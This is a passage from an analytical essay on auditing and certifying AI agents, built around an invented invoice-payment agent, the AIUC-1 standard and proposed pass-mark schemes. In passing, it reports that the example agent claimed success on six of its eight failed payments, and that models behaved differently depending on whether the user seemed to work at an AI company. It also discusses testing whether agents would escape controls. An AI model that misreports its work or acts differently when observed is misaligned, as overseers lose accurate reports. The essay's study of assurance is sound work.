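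That is much less than "the agent is safe". If the statement left out the version number, a salesman could use it to sell version 3, and if it didn't mention the filters, a customer could switch them off and still expect 92%. The auditor can sign the statement because it has a record of each fact. To sign that the agent is safe, it would also have to know who will use the agent and what a wrong payment would cost them.

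Even this statement is slightly too strong. In the invented annex, the model's supplier doesn't identify its checkpoints, so the auditor can vouch only for whatever the supplier was running on those dates. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through, the 92 combines results from two models.

### Changes that take the agent outside the audit

In July 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted on how banks and insurers should adopt AI. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists changes that should make a firm revisit an earlier assessment, including changes to the model, its instructions, its tools, its permissions and the people who use it. A new kind of attack should also lead the firm to revisit the assessment, even if the agent stays the same.

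| Change to the invoice agent | Why the old result may not apply | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on a new model version | The new model may fail on different invoices | All the tasks |
| It can edit suppliers' bank details | The auditor never tested this tool | Fraudulent requests to change an account |
| Its payment limit rises from $5,000 to $50,000 | One error can now cost ten times as much | Large payments and the checks on them |
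| Firms that trade abroad start using it | It got only 14 of 20 unusual invoices right | More invoices in foreign currencies |
| Thieves discover a trick that fools similar agents | The auditor didn't test deliberate fraud | The trick |

The fourth change can lower the success rate without anyone touching the software, because it changes the mix of invoices.

AIUC generally prefers to retest only what a change affects, if someone can show what the change did not affect. That is easy to show for a new payment limit but hard for a new model, which could alter anything the agent does.

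Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a stricter rule. Their "Trust Certificate" carries a digital signature tied to the agent's code and to the versions of the model and the industry rules behind the tests. Any change to these invalidates the certificate, so nobody has to argue about which changes matter. But a developer that changes its code every week would need 52 certificates a year, which would cost $2.6 million at $50,000 an audit. The rule is therefore practical only if most of the testing is automatic, as Tuan and Sanyal intend.

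A strict rule also depends on somebody noticing the change. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) studies agents that employees without engineering training build for their own departments. An expired permission or an altered tool can make such an agent unreliable while it keeps producing answers. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, nobody knew, when asked, how anyone would find out that an agent had stopped working correctly or who would be told.

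Levy and Berger recommend regularly checking an agent against a short written list, such as whether it can still reach its documents, whether its tools return the expected fields, and whether a named person is responsible for it. Their prototype reached the expected decision in all six test cases, but they had written both the cases and the expected answers. The trial suggests such checks are workable but doesn't show how many real failures they would catch.

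An expiry date limits how long a certificate stays in force after a change that nobody notices. It is a crude safeguard, because if the supplier replaces the model the day after the audit, a six-month certificate will be out of date for almost the full six months.

### Seven reasons for withholding a stamp

One reason many auditors give no pass-fail stamp is that the field has no agreed criteria for one. The UK AI Security Institute said in its *Early lessons* that the science was too young for certification. In September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. This is a strong reason not to certify that an agent would never try to escape its controls, since experts don't agree on how to test for that. It is a weak reason to withhold a verdict on the invoice agent, because buyer and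 seller can easily agree, without the rest of the field, that the right supplier should get the right amount once.

Audit results may not carry over to real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone". In August, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When users appeared to work at AI companies, the models tended to give more cautious answers and to reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who appears to be a researcher might see somewhat better behaviour than a customer would.

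Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Before a release, there is also little real use to sample outside the company. A detailed report has the same weakness as a pass-fail stamp based on the same tests, but it has room to explain that weakness.

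**Tests can't show that an agent has no faults.** After 300 clean runs, the invoice agent could still have a failure rate of 1%. Even AIUC, which sells certificates, states that assurance "does not guarantee safety". But this objection alone would also rule out certificates for aircraft software. Tuan and Sanyal point out that aviation, medicine and car-making have long had standards for checking software before use, with stricter checks where a failure would be more dangerous. Those industries accept some remaining risk because they have agreed how much checking is enough. Developers of AI agents have no such agreement, so this objection is another form of the first one.

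Brundage and colleagues warned that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days. That is a good argument against a stamp with no date or version. A certificate that expires when the agent changes largely avoids the problem, if people check whether it has expired.

**Liability.** Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent at a Vietnamese bank that compared new customers with a United Nations sanctions list. It missed two matches because a setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnam's anti-money-laundering law, the bank, not the vendor, is liable for such a miss. If an auditor had certified the agent, the bank would have had an obvious reason to seek compensation from the auditor. METR's warning not to treat its work as formal oversight probably makes such claims harder, whatever METR's reason for it.

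Accountants also face liability for the opinions they sign, but they still sign them because they charge for the risk and limit what the opinions cover. Liability therefore better explains why an auditor might want to issue a narrow certificate than why it would issue none. Customers may also trust an auditor more if it would lose money by being wrong.

**Misuse in marketing.** Desai warns that when an assessment leaves out major risks, customers may mistake a favourable report for a broader endorsement. BSI, which audits companies' controls for AIUC's certificate, tells them in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that certification helps to demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". The word "enough" makes this defensible, but a hurried buyer will remember "safe". AIUC had asked the Financial Stability Board to make clear that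 certification does not guarantee safety.

Refusing to issue a stamp doesn't prevent this. A developer can advertise that a respected auditor tested its agent, and leave out the findings.

AIUC says that the financial institution, not the assessor, decides whether an agent is within the risks it is willing to take. AIUC is right about the release decision, because an auditor doesn't know what a bank would gain from the agent or how much it can afford to lose. But an auditor can still judge whether a claim is true and leave the release to somebody else. The audits that Illinois will require divide the work this way.

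### Why buyers still need a yes or no

A buyer has to buy the agent or turn it down, an insurer has to offer cover or refuse it, and a regulator has to allow the agent onto the market or keep it off, even if the audit reports a score such as 92%. According to Tuan and Sanyal, Vietnam's AI law, for example, treats AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and requires compliance by September 2027.

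If the auditor gives only findings, each reader has to turn them into a decision. At the 500 small firms that might use the invoice agent, probably nobody is qualified to do this. Many will look for the number in the summary that sounds highest, 92%, and treat it as a pass. An auditor who withholds a verdict out of modesty may therefore leave the decision to people who know much less.

AIUC suggests that assessments of important or risky uses should end in a written conclusion. The conclusion would identify the system, the limits on its operation, the evidence, the remaining risks, the conditions of approval and the person who made the decision. It would also list the changes that call for another assessment, so a buyer would get an answer and know when it needs to be revisited.

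A certificate can be clearer when it covers one narrow property. Suppose an auditor certifies that the bank rejects every payment from the agent to an account that isn't on an approved list. A small firm can understand this at once, and an engineer can check it by reading the bank's rule and trying to break it, which is more conclusive than counting successful payments. Yes-or-no answers suit this kind of property but are a poor fit for "trustworthy", because an agent can be reliable at paying a $50 invoice and very bad at handling a forged one.

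A certificate may lead developers to focus on what it covers. If it covers only the approved list, a developer may neglect wrong amounts, which account for five of the agent's eight failures.

### AIUC-1 in its own words

AIUC-1 is AIUC's standard for AI agents. The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 requirements, not counting two that AIUC has retired. The 51 cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and wider harm to society. Some concern the agent itself, such as preventing unauthorised tool use. Others concern the company behind the agent, which must, for example, have a plan for what to do after a harmful failure and name the person who approves each kind of important change.

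The standard requires outside experts to test the agent at least every three months, which is frequent for the field. They look for harmful answers, off-topic answers, invented facts, improper use of tools, and other serious risks the company has identified. The company must also arrange attacks on the agent, such as hidden instructions. But none of the 51 requirements sets a pass mark, so a buyer can't tell from a certificate how often the agent failed.

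AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". For an agent that handles payments, the distinction matters a great deal:

- Caps on transactions and a log of tool calls are "shoulds".
- Human approval of sensitive actions is a "may".
- Keeping logs is a "should", but making them tamper-evident is a "may".

A certified invoice agent could therefore send money that no person had approved and record the payment in a log that the developer could rewrite. For help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the recommended evidence is test results from the company that developed the underlying model, so the certificate adds little independent evidence about those risks.

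Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls, while AIUC conducts the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser reviews an earlier version of AIUC-1 and finds several problems with this arrangement. The company seeking the certificate picks the auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC accredits the auditors, whereas accredited certification bodies handle certification for ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. AIUC also sells insurance that a company can get once it has the certificate. Zeltser compares this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when payments from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings.

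AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money on bad agents. But according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer and doesn't carry the full risk, which weakens the argument. Drata (2026) puts the available cover at up to $50 million, so the partner has a strong reason to care about the tests. The founders' argument would be stronger if the partner also had a say in them.

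Speed is another concern. When Schellman announced that it would audit for AIUC-1, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the partnership made certification "faster and more efficient". Zeltser warns that promises of fast and easy audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. In an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Schellman says that AIUC's team also helps companies find and close gaps. Yet Desai, who runs Schellman, thinks a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Helping a company close a gap and then certifying the result comes close to reviewing one's own work.

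The company goes through a new assessment every year. Fin, which sells AI agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for 12 months if testing continues at least every three months. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. They should also ask which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered.

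AIUC tells financial firms that a supplier's certificate doesn't by itself demonstrate that an agent is properly configured in their own systems, and that they remain accountable for it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can spread the same false confidence widely, though it hopes to be one of those providers. AIUC-1 looks most useful as evidence that a company has basic controls and lets outsiders test its agent regularly, but a buyer who wants an error rate needs the test results.

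### A pass mark of 95%

Tuan and Sanyal do set a pass mark. Their scheme starts with a written description of what the agent may do, which rules it must obey and how independently it may act. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry's rules, and an AI model marks each of the agent's responses as a pass or a fail. The pass rate determines the verdict:

- **Approved**, at 95% or more: the agent can go into use.
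- **Conditional**, from 80% up to 95%: a suitably authorised person must review it first.
- **Rejected**, below 80%: the system blocks it.

The block, which is still a design, would run in the infrastructure that hosts the agent, so that the agent's own software couldn't bypass it.

The invoice agent would be rated Conditional with 92 passes in 100. It would be Approved if tested only on ordinary invoices, where it scored 97.5%, and Rejected if tested only on unusual ones, where it scored 70%. Whoever chooses the mix of invoices can therefore choose the verdict without changing the agent.

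Chance also affects the verdict. Suppose another agent passes 96 of 100 scenarios and is Approved. The 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 90% to 98%, so the true rate could easily be below the pass mark. An agent with a true rate of 93% would pass at least 95 scenarios about 29% of the time. If its developer could submit it three times, with new scenarios each time, the chance of at least one approval would be 64%, so any scheme of this kind needs a rule about retakes.

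Good agents can be rejected through the same luck. An agent with a true rate of 96% deserves approval but would fail to get it about 21% of the time.

More runs reduce both errors. A stricter rule is to approve an agent only if the lower end of its interval is at least 95%, which requires a perfect score on 100 runs or at least 964 passes on 1,000. The table gives the chance of approval under each rule.

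| Agent's true pass rate | 95 of 100 | 950 of 1,000 | Lower end at least 95%, 100 runs | Lower end at least 95%, 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 29% | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 62% | 54% | Under 1% | 2% |
| 96% | 79% | 95% | 2% | 29% |
| 98% | 98% | Over 99% | 13% | Over 99% |
| 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 37% | Over 99% |

The stricter rule is nearly useless with 100 runs, because it rejects almost two-thirds of agents that are right 99% of the time. With 1,000 runs it works well for agents comfortably above the mark, but it still rejects most of those that are right 96% of the time. Those rejections may be acceptable where a wrong approval does far more harm than a delay. For a cheap tool whose mistakes are easy to reverse, requiring 950 correct runs out of 1,000 is probably better. Under either rule, the commissioner pays for ten times as many runs as in a 100-run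 test.

The pass rate also treats all failures alike, a weakness that more runs would not fix. Tuan and Sanyal describe some rules that an agent must never break, such as that a bank's agent must not tell customers the bank has reported them for suspicious activity. But their formula for the verdict uses only the pass rate, so an agent that broke this rule in 4 of 100 scenarios and did everything else correctly would be Approved. The scheme should also block approval after any such breach.

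The tests may also leave out much of what matters. Tuan and Sanyal want the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable rules. In their pilot, their method covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 requirements, compared with 33.1% for a method that combines invented types of user with types of situation. Their method had no statistically reliable advantage over giving a model only the agent's role and industry.

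They also planted 25 faults in agents. When the agents ran, tests from their method caught 40% of the faults and tests from the simple prompt caught 48%, though the pattern differed with other models. They say the pilot did not validate the certificate's requirements. An approval based on tests like these would mean that the agent passed 95% of scenarios covering about half the rules, but the exact threshold would make the approval look much firmer.

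### Wording between silence and a stamp

An auditor can report a result in several forms between publishing nothing and declaring the product approved. The invoice agent's result appears below in each form.

| Form | Wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Findings only | "Version 2.1 completed 92 of 100 test payments correctly (95% interval: 85% to 96%). It reported success in six of its eight failures." | Readers must decide what this means for them |
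| Opinion on a stated claim | "The developer claims that version 2.1 completes at least 90% of supplier payments correctly. Our results do not establish this, because they are also compatible with 85%." | The developer chose the claim |
| Conditional approval | "Version 2.1 is adequate for ordinary invoices in English, if a person checks every payment before the bank sends it and staff handle unusual invoices." | Somebody has to enforce the conditions |
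| Certificate with an expiry date | "On 20 November 2026 version 2.1 met the requirement to complete at least 90% of ordinary invoices correctly. Valid until 20 May 2027, or until any change to the model, harness, tools or filters." | Readers may overlook the word "ordinary" |
| Stamp | "Approved" | Readers can't tell what the auditor approved, or for whom |

The opinion needs at least three possible answers, because "not established" is different from "false". The Discovery Certification Protocol uses "Inconclusive" for claims that are not established. Levy and Berger also separate what is unknown from what an outsider cannot verify. If an auditor hasn't checked whether the agent can read a supplier's latest price list, the answer is unknown, and a test could settle it. If the model's provider won't identify the checkpoint, more testing won't help, and the auditor should name the document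 that would settle the question.

The conditional approval assumes that people checking the payments will catch the errors, which the auditor didn't test. Each firm sends about 20 invoices a day, so checking them at a minute each takes a manageable 20 minutes. If the checkers catch three-quarters of the errors, the 800 wrong payments a day fall to 200. After weeks of mostly correct payments, they may catch fewer. The auditor could find out by slipping some wrong payments into a trial and counting how many the checkers catch.

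The certificate in the table overstates the agent's reliability if the auditor decided to certify only ordinary invoices after seeing the failures on unusual ones. The agent completed 78 of 80 ordinary invoices correctly, and the interval of 91% to 99% is above 90%. But with enough ways to divide the invoices, an auditor can nearly always find a group that passes. The auditor should write down the narrower requirement before testing the agent on new invoices.

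For this agent, the auditor should report the findings and the opinion together, and can add the conditional approval once somebody has tested the human checks. A certificate would be worth paying for if many buyers wanted the same answer. Whichever form the auditor uses, the contract should let the developer quote the wording only in full and with its date. Otherwise the developer could turn "at least 90% of ordinary invoices" into "certified over 90% accurate" on its website.
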